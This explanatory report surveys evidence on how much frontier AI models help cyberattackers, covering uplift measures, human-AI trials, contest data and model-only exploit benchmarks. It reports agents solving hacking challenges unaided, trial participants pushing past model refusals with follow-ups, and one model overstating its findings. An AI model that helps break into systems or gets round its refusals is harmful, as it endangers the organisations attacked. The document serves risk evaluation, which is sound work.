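# How much frontier AI models help cyberattackers, and what a well-funded human operator could do with them

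## Uplift, attackers and the stages of a cyberattack

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, steal from or disable someone else's computer systems. Much of the work is reading, writing and running code, and much of the rest is deceiving people, usually by email. Frontier language models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, can do some of both. Uplift is the difference this makes to an attacker's success, speed or cost, compared with the same attacker using other available tools. Its size depends on what the attack involves, who carries it out and what they could have done without the model.

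### An attack from start to finish

Marlow Freight is an invented company with 300 employees, a customer website, an office network and a warehouse system it cannot go a day without. A small criminal group plans a ransomware attack, in which it would lock the company's files and demand payment for the key.

The crew begins with reconnaissance. It collects staff names and addresses and works out which programs and versions the company exposes to the internet. Next it needs first access, a foothold inside the company. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report from the Atlantic Council think tank, describes two common ways to get it, which are stealing a legitimate user's login and exploiting a flaw in the software.

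Such a flaw is a vulnerability, and an exploit is a working method of using it to gain control or access. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no repair exists. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has already disclosed, usually with a repair, but that remains on many systems because nobody has installed the update. Marlow's website runs on a package whose maker published a repair five weeks ago, and Marlow has not installed it, so the crew can get in with an n-day. If Marlow had been up to date, the crew would have needed a stolen login or a zero-day. Finding a zero-day can take months of specialised research, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025).

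The crew now controls one web server, through an account with few privileges. It looks for ways to gain more, ideally those of an administrator, and then moves from machine to machine: to the office network, to the server that holds the backups, to the warehouse system. The crew tends to alternate between these two activities, since a new machine may offer a better account, which in turn gives access to more machines. Finally, it carries out its objective by copying the customer records, encrypting the files and leaving a ransom note. A spy would have only copied the records and stayed for months, while a saboteur would have attacked the warehouse machinery.

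The crew needs to avoid detection at every stage. Marlow has a part-time IT contractor and an alarm log that nobody reads at night. A large bank has an active defender, a person or system that watches the network during an attack and responds to it, so the crew can lose everything it has gained so far if it makes a clumsy attempt there.

Security professionals divide the sequence in several ways. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database of attackers' tactics and techniques, has 14 tactics, which Hamin and Scott group into five phases much like those above. For judging AI, it matters more that the stages form a chain than where exactly the boundaries fall. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build nine models of typical attacks. They assume the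 attacker must succeed at every step in the model, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attackers succeed at four of them 90% of the time but at the fifth only 2% of the time. The whole attack then works about 1.3% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.02). An AI model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to 2%, while one that raised only the hard step, from 2% to 20%, would raise it to 13%. Rodriguez and colleagues call such a hard step a bottleneck and argue that tests should concentrate there. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the probabilities is a simplification, because it leaves out partial successes and optional steps that only improve the odds.

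### Attackers and what money buys them

Four types of attacker recur in the evidence. The novice has no relevant training. The technically trained non-specialist, such as a programmer or network administrator, can write code and understand error messages but has little or no practice at breaking into systems. The skilled criminal crew breaks into systems for a living, while the state service does so on government orders, with its own specialists and tools.

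The research organisation RAND grades cyber operations, rather than the people behind them, on a scale from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). OC1 covers amateur attempts. OC3 includes operations by cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist groups, because defending against all of these takes a comparable investment. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, and the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise.

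Hamin and Scott ask two separate questions about these groups: whether AI improves attackers who are already skilled, and whether it lets new people carry out attacks. Improving skilled attackers would mainly endanger sensitive systems that only experts can reach today. An influx of new attackers would mean many more attacks of middling quality, and Hamin and Scott doubt that ordinary organisations would cope well with a surge. Anthropic, after mapping a year of misuse of its own models, questions the habit of judging an attacker's risk by technical sophistication.

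The operator is the person or team that chooses targets, directs the models and uses what they gain. Funding is separate from skill, though the two usually go together. A well-funded operator can pay for model use, staff, infrastructure (the servers and accounts they work from) and finished goods such as exploits, stolen logins and ready-made access to a company. Criminals known as access brokers obtain and sell this access. Murray and colleagues' scenarios include an attacker who buys logins and another who works as a broker.

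The price of an attempt depends largely on its token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write. A token is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, so an attempt in which the model reads 50 million tokens and writes 2 million would cost $480. Long attempts reread a lot of the same text, which OpenAI bills at $0.40 per million tokens. If 45 million of the 50 million input tokens were repeats, the price would drop to $138. A thousand attempts at the full price would cost $480,000, which a successful ransomware crew could afford but most individuals could not.

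Money and models can also substitute for each other. A crew that can buy a login to Marlow Freight gains little from a model that is good at first access, so any uplift has to come from later stages or from attacking more companies at once. But staff can also make a model more useful. In a small experiment in June 2023, Hamin and Scott found that novices were poorly equipped to notice ChatGPT's false answers. Experienced staff catch more of those errors, although this advantage has presumably shrunk now that AI tools run their own code and check whether it works.

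### Uplift as a difference

The idea of uplift is the same in other fields. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who study biology, ask whether AI models enable novices to do better than they would with the internet alone. For success rates the definition is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The second term is the counterfactual, what the same attacker would have achieved without the model, and it takes as much care to measure as the first. A model that correctly explains a well-known attack provides almost no uplift if the attacker could find the same explanation with a search engine.

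Uplift can also be measured in time and cost. If a task takes ten days without AI and four with it, the uplift in time is six days, or a speed-up of 2.5 times. Speed comparisons can mislead because they usually include only the people who finished. If AI lets weaker participants finish who otherwise wouldn't, their slow times make the speed-up look smaller than it is. For cost, a useful measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A crew that spends $20,000 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time pays $50,000 per success. If AI adds $1,000 to each attempt and raises the success rate to 60%, the crew pays $35,000 per success.

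Relative and absolute gains can tell very different stories. The figures below are invented.

| | Novices | Skilled crews |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 0.2% | 40% |
| Success rate with AI | 1% | 60% |
| Relative gain | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| Uplift in percentage points | 0.8 | 20 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 8 | 200 |

In this example, it would be accurate to report that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, even though they would still fail 99 times in 100. The skilled crews have a smaller multiple but gain 25 times as many extra successes per attempt. Novices may be far more numerous, however. If they made 100,000 attempts in a year and the crews made 500, AI would add 800 successful attacks by novices and 100 by crews. A percentage-point increase is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline, and estimating how many more attacks would succeed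 also requires the number of attempts.

Estimates of uplift also depend on the baseline. Murray and colleagues start from a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. A trial might instead give its control group search engines and ordinary hacking tools. A developer deciding whether to release a new model compares it with a world in which attackers already have last year's models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. AI as a whole can give attackers a lot of uplift even if one more model adds little, so figures with different baselines are not directly comparable.

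### Capability, uplift and harm

Autonomous capability is what a model can do by itself once someone has given it a goal. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Harm is the damage that results. Writers on AI risk often confuse the three, usually by treating a high test score as a measure of danger, but any one of them can be high while another is low.

A model that could break into a company unaided might still add little to a state service whose own specialists could do the same, or to a novice who cannot get the model to use that ability. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found little clear uplift in a trial with 2025 AI models, and half of the participants who had AI ran into refusals. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber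 within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to 2026 AI agents, which solved them with little human guidance. Because the agents ran on newer models, the contrast does not isolate the effect of removing the human, but it does show how far the results of a trial with people can fall below what models do alone.

A model can also give attackers considerable uplift even if it would score zero on a test of autonomous attacks. For example, a crew targeting Norwegian companies might be able to do everything except write a convincing email in Norwegian. A model that can write the email would remove that obstacle, even if it would fail at every later stage of the attack.

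For harm, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 crews each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $400,000 of damage per success. The damage comes to $40 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only half, the total would grow about fivefold, to some $200 million, because the factors multiply. The framework also distinguishes efficacy uplift (a better chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish capability uplift, which gives people skills they lacked, from throughput uplift, which lets them do more of what they could already do, and faster.

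A model can provide large uplift but cause little harm if only vetted users have access to it, if few people want to carry out the attack in question, or if the likely victims have already patched their software. An attack can also do grave damage with almost no contribution from AI. For example, a ransomware attack could close a hospital even if AI was used only to edit the ransom note.

The formula is more useful for showing where a claim is incomplete than for producing a number, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that all the attackers in a scenario use AI fully and have complete access to its dangerous capabilities, which raises the estimates. Their benchmarks do not measure social engineering (deceiving people), so they extrapolate the estimates for that part of an attack from hacking skill.

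### The kinds of test, and the models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups the tests by method. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that any model can take. It makes models easy to compare unless their training data included the answers or they score too high for the test to separate them. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. The task specifies exactly what to look for, and real attackers seldom have that information. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines on which a model can attempt a whole attack, often with no active defender present. In a red-team exercise, human experts probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities. This can reveal unexpected abilities, but the results are hard to compare between teams.

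Of these methods, only the controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers give AI to some participants but not others, then compare the two groups. Trials are slow, though, so the models tested may be a generation old by the time the results are published.

Some evaluations report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate with a cap on tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A two-hour horizon at 80% would mean that the model completes four in five of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

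The remaining source, records of real attacks, gives the most direct evidence of harm but is often the vaguest about AI's role. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) complain in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that most public reports give the final damage but leave out how the attack was carried out.

Four models come up repeatedly. Claude Mythos Preview is a restricted-access Anthropic model from spring 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model from mid-2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI представила новые модели ИИ GPT-6.2 Astra и GPT-6.2 Sol*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs 20% less per token.

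## Trials that compare people with and without AI

A controlled trial of uplift should assign AI access at random, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated hackers than people who don't. Very few researchers have run such a trial for offensive hacking. The main one, which AISI commissioned from RAND, covers attackers below expert level.

### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

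Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work.

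The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Across the chains and groups, the differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them even if AI had no effect.

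AI helped novices most on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than a boost at every step. Help with the early steps does little to raise the chance of finishing if a later bottleneck remains. It could still affect how many people try and how long they persist, and Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

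Half of the AI users ran into refusals, and 40% of those, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The results therefore apply to models with their safeguards in place. An attacker using a model that never refuses might have gained more.

### Why an 18-point gap can be insignificant

The margin of error on the difference between two success rates is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

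where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For illustration, suppose RAND's participants had split evenly between two tiers, which would give about 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and suppose about half of them finished the easiest chain. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 22 points.

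The uplift for novices would be 18 points, give or take 22. The true value could plausibly be anything from −4 points, meaning AI made novices slightly worse, to +40 points, a very large gain. This range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But AI may still have helped, because a trial of this size cannot distinguish a large benefit from none.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. On the same assumptions, a trial with 40 people per group would detect a true 18-point uplift only a little over a third of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 120 people per group, or 240 novices in total, more than took part in RAND's trial.

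Comparing uplift between the two tiers is even harder because all four groups contribute random variation. The uplifts of 18 and 5 points differ by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points. Detecting a 13-point difference with 80% power would take about 460 people in each group, or over 1,800 in all. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe their evidence that novices gain more as limited.

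If none of 40 people finishes one of the harder chains, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. A trial of this size would probably have found no statistically significant difference even if AI had raised novices' chances from 0.1% to 5%. That fiftyfold increase would matter a great deal if thousands of novices were trying.

A crossover design needs fewer people because everyone works both with and without AI and so serves as their own comparison. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of freelance developers who patch software with AI help, uses this design and estimates that it needs 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect. But participants learn from the first round, and researchers need pairs of equally hard challenges. That is manageable for short patching tasks but expensive for whole attacks that take up to eight hours.

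### Speed among the people who finished

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant. AI also affects who finishes, so the finishers with AI may differ in other ways from those without it, even though participants were randomly assigned.

Suppose a trial gives AI to one group of 40 novices but not to another group of 40. In each group, 16 people could finish the task without AI, taking five hours on average. With AI, those 16 take two hours on average, and seven weaker people also finish, taking six hours on average. The average for all 23 finishers with AI is 3.2 hours, so AI appears to make people about 1.6 times faster, although it makes the 16 who would have finished anyway 2.5 times faster.

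The bias can also make AI seem to save more time than it did, if refusals lead the slower members of the AI group to give up, leaving only the quick ones in the comparison. A fairer method reports what share of each group has finished after one hour, two hours and so on, counting people who gave up as unfinished.

### The same challenges given to an agent

Sperisen and colleagues later gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They report that the models solved each challenge in under an hour, and that model use for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers supervised lightly, to work around hung processes.

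The change from chatbots to agents matters here, as do the newer models. Someone using a chatbot has to copy an error message into the chat, read the reply, type the next command and judge whether it worked. A novice can make a mistake at any of these steps, for instance by leaving out the line of the error message that matters. An agent runs the command itself, reads the full output and tries something else if it fails, without waiting for a person.

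Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that players in hacking contests widely describe a step-change in January and February 2026, at about the time RAND's trial ended. They link it to longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) more than to any single new model. With a long enough window, an agent can hold a whole challenge and a long record of its own attempts.

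The retest had no participants and no group without AI, so it does not count as a second trial. It does not show how many novices would manage to install Claude Code, describe the target adequately or notice when the agent had gone wrong. The runs were also not all independent. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which reduced the time and cost of the run.

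Even so, the retest is hard to dismiss, because almost none of the original participants finished the harder chains and the novice baseline is therefore close to zero. If novices with an agent succeeded even half as often as the agent did when the researchers ran it, the uplift on these challenges would be tens of percentage points, far more than sampling error could explain. The bigger doubt is how well the challenges represent real targets. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That claim goes further than their test supports, because every target in the test was known to be breakable and nobody was defending it.

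### People and agents with the same models

A university contest comes closer to separating the person's contribution from the model's. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour CTF competition on campus with 17 newly written challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also ran the same three models as autonomous agents on those challenges.

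The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours, and the model use cost about $95. Since many competitors had access to the same models and did much worse, Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the limiting factor.

The chat logs support this. Participants most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They typically ran a suggested command and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The challenges' author, who reviewed several logs, thought such users were effectively just an interface between the AI and the system.

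The comparison is somewhat favorable to the agents. Tang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent software and model, so the second-place score is the best of 12. The same software scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model. Each agent also had up to three attempts at every challenge. Removing the person also meant replacing a chat assistant with software that ran commands itself, so the contest did not test how well a person directing an agent would do.

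The study also had no control group without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it does compare participants by their experience with AI. Those with more experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Among participants with little CTF knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached medium or high scores. Among those with neither CTF knowledge nor AI experience, 85% solved at most one challenge.

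Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges participants said they had already solved with AI. Solving those challenges is practice at hacking as well as prompting, so the success of experienced participants may owe as much to their hacking skill as to their skill with AI. The result therefore doesn't establish that skill with AI can replace skill at hacking.

The logs of people new to AI contained 91% of the errors caused by safeguards. One participant, for example, asked for a target's social security number, and the model refused. If the same pattern occurred in RAND's trial, safeguards would have held novices back more than technical participants, and the novices' uplift without safeguards could be larger than 18 points.

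### Whether novices or experts gain more

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge with no AI beyond ordinary search engines, then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 405B, Meta's own model. Time pressure could have reduced any gains from AI, but practice could have inflated them, because the round with AI always came second.

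The other comparison is much larger but much less controlled. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams.

| Comparison | Less skilled | More skilled | Random assignment |
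|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues: completing the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues: phases of an attack completed | +22% | −6% | No |
| Hack The Box: solve rate, AI teams against human-only teams | 3.2 times (all active teams) | 1.69 times (top 5%) | No |
| Aguirre and colleagues: speed among finishers | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | Yes |
| Hack The Box: speed among solvers | 1.4 times (all solving teams) | 4.1 times (top 5%) | No |

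In all three comparisons, AI appeared to help less skilled people more with completing the task, although neither of Wan and colleagues' figures was statistically significant. The results on speed conflict: AI may have narrowed the gap between novices and others in RAND's trial, but in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, the AI teams' lead was larger at higher ranks. The claim that experienced teams gain most from AI therefore depends on the NeuroGrid speed figures, which have several problems.

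The teams chose their own category. Entering an AI team meant being willing and able to set up an agent, which probably screened out many casual entrants. Of the human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge, 54% solved none, compared with about 27% of the AI teams. Some of that gap must come from differences in who entered. But some human-only teams may have secretly used AI, in which case the comparison understates what AI adds. Macaulay and colleagues describe AI use in recent contests as common and note that rules about it are hard to implement online.

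Hack The Box also sorted the teams into tiers by their final ranking. A mediocre team that AI lifted into the top 5% would count as elite, so the figures for that tier do not show how AI affects people who were already elite. The tier is also small, with only six AI teams if Hack The Box took the top 5% within each category.

Published accounts of the speed results also disagree. Hack The Box's report says AI teams were 43% faster across all solving teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. The 43% and 12.5% figures could both be true, since the second covers only lower-ranked teams, but Help Net Security's account contradicts Hack The Box's.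 The overall speed figure deserves little weight until Hack The Box publishes the underlying times.

The 3.2-fold advantage in solve rate depends partly on how Hack The Box calculated it. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged these ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose half the teams in both categories solve one challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams solve another. The ratios are 1 and 5, so the average advantage is threefold, even though the average solve rates are 27.5% for AI teams and 25.5% for human-only teams. The plain solve rates in NeuroGrid still show a substantial gap. On the easiest challenges, they were 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams.

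Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these results too. It sells training for both people and AI agents, and the report carries the slogan "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025" and advises security managers to build teams fluent in AI. But the company also published less flattering results. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32, and every AI team failed to solve the same three.

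A later brief, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 business contest had accounts for AI agents, although only 54 teams in the whole contest did. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents improved their results. Strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. The figures do suggest that skilled people find agents worth using, which is some evidence that AI has something to offer them.

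Even if the ratios in the table were exact, they would not show who gains more, because experts start from a higher baseline and a smaller multiple can still mean more extra successes. Contest scores also have a ceiling, so a team that already solves nearly everything can barely improve its score, however much AI might help it against a harder target.

The evidence leans towards AI improving the chance of finishing easy and medium tasks more for less skilled people than for more skilled ones. There is very little evidence on how much it helps experts with problems that are hard for them.

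### Experts with 2026 models

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled trial of offensive experts working with 2026 models. RAND left experts out, and Wan and colleagues' experts used a model from 2024. They had some praise for how it evaluated possible next steps but criticized how it picked specific exploits. One complaint was that it often slowed them down by giving more help than necessary.

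The nearest evidence comes from reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Attackers use it to find vulnerabilities, and defenders use it to study malware. An earlier study by Basque and colleagues had 48 people, both experts and novices, reverse engineer two small programs and looked at how they worked with a language model. The study's default model was GPT-4o, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025).

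Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. They scored each model's understanding of the programs on a seven-point scale and compared the results with those of the top-ranked human analysts. At the usual level of confidence, they could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or the open-weight Kimi K3 was more than one point worse than those analysts on either program.

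But nobody in this study worked with these models. An expert working with Claude Opus 4.8 might do far better than either would alone, or might only slow the model down, as some students in Tang and colleagues' contest seem to have done. The two programs were also small, and Doria and colleagues found that many larger ones would not fit in a model's context window. Experts might help most with these larger programs, where somebody has to decide which parts to examine.

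Results from these trials can be out of date by the time they are published. RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published the results in late May, by which time publicly available agents could solve all of its challenges. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems of running such trials. The solutions they document include standard task libraries and versioned infrastructure for evaluations. Having challenges ready in advance could let researchers start a trial soon after a new model is released.

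Recruiting experts would still be a problem. The challenges would have to be hard enough that experts often fail without AI, or the trial couldn't show how much AI helps them. If about half succeeded without AI, the trial would again need about 120 people per group to reliably detect an 18-percentage-point gain. That means finding about 240 skilled hackers who can each spare a day or more.

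## Tests of models on single hacking skills

Testing a model on its own takes far less time than running a trial with people, so these tests cover the 2026 models that trials have not included. Most test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. They measure what a model can do alone, which is only indirect evidence of how much it helps a human attacker.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

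The two skills that matter most are finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. An attacker finds a vulnerability by reading or probing software for flaws, such as a program that writes more data into memory than it has set aside room for. To build an exploit, the attacker crafts an input that misuses the flaw precisely enough to gain something, ideally the ability to run any command on the machine, which specialists call arbitrary code execution. Many flaws can only be used to crash the program.

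An attack with a zero-day requires both finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, while an attack with an n-day mainly requires building the exploit, because the software maker's announcement and patch already reveal where the flaw is. If models improved only at building exploits, the main victims would be organisations that install updates slowly, such as Marlow Freight. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. If models improved only at finding flaws, defenders might benefit more than attackers, since a defender can repair a flaw without building an exploit for it.

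A model that gets better at finding flaws won't necessarily get better at exploiting them, or vice versa, partly because the two kinds of attempt fail in different ways. A suspected flaw can look convincing but turn out to be harmless, and somebody has to spend time checking. An exploit either works or doesn't, so a model can test its own attempts and keep trying. The skills are still connected, because a model that is good at building exploits can use them to check which of its suspected flaws are real.

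A model's scores for finding vulnerabilities and for exploiting them can be far apart. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to selected customers. According to OpenAI figures reported in Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, it found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in a test without access to source code but completed 95% of the tasks on an exploit benchmark with targets such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. The scores come from different tests, so the size of the gap means little, but a single score for hacking ability would have hidden it.

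### AISI's graded tasks

AISI sorts its CTFs into four levels of difficulty, which it calls technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The names describe the tasks, which the model attempts alone. A high score at the technical non-expert level therefore means that the model can solve easy tasks, not that it helped people without expertise to succeed.

In spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

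AISI averaged this figure over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. The same average could come from two different patterns. If Mythos Preview had a 73% chance of solving any task on each try, it would solve about 98% of them within three tries (1 − 0.27³). If it always solved 73% of the tasks and never solved the others, extra tries would add nothing. Its actual performance is presumably somewhere between these two cases. An operator who can pay for retries would gain much more from a model that fails at random than from one that always fails at the same tasks.

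AISI also found GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring as Mythos Preview, to be among the strongest it had tested, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. CTFs are becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it has retired its internal CTF set because recent models have saturated it.

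### Whether Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills when it announced Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI checked that claim against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index and plotted the models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the index is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview beat the trend than it is of any particular gap between the two models.

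Epoch gives two reasons why some observers had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

Harder benchmarks separate the models better. *ExploitGym* contains 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and the model has to turn that input into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). However, the benchmark's creators told Epoch that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow arbitrary code execution. If 65% do, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 about 21%.

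The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding them in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure important software, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities on the same budget.

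Epoch also considers curl, a heavily audited code library. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But several AI scanners had reportedly checked curl already, so there may have been little left to find. The result is good evidence that earlier tools worked well, but it doesn't show much about how Mythos Preview would do on software that nobody has scanned, which attackers can look for.

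Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at building exploits. Its advantage at finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That would still save an operator a lot of time.

### What ten experts at XBOW found

XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten XBOW experts tried Mythos Preview by hand and on the company's benchmarks. They thought the model was extremely powerful at finding flaws in source code, and good but less powerful at confirming that a flaw could be exploited. This seems at first to contradict Epoch.

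For its web benchmark, XBOW runs old versions of open-source applications with known flaws. To pass, a model must demonstrate a way to use the flaw within 80 actions. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Mythos Preview did worse without the running website than without the source code, even though all the benchmark's flaws were visible in the code. Real sites should be even harder, because many of their flaws come from configuration or from how otherwise safe components fit together.

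I think the two accounts are compatible, because they compare different things.

Epoch compares Mythos Preview with earlier models at each skill, while XBOW ranks the model's two skills against each other. A model can improve most at the skill in which it is still weaker. Epoch questions how much better Mythos Preview is than its predecessors for the same money, though it does not deny that the model is good at finding flaws. XBOW's cost estimates support this doubt, since a cheaper model with more time was often the better buy.

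The experts found the model's judgment mixed. The model overstated the practical importance of its findings, and it sometimes dismissed real flaws because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria. When XBOW asked whether given scripts were safe to run against a live site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. An attacker who runs the wrong script may crash the target or alert its owner, so an operator with good judgment can still help.

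XBOW sells software that connects models to live sites, so it benefits if customers believe that live access matters most. The web benchmark is also internal, and Epoch could not confirm further details about it.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model receives an objective and has to find its own way in, through either a new vulnerability or a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

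| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

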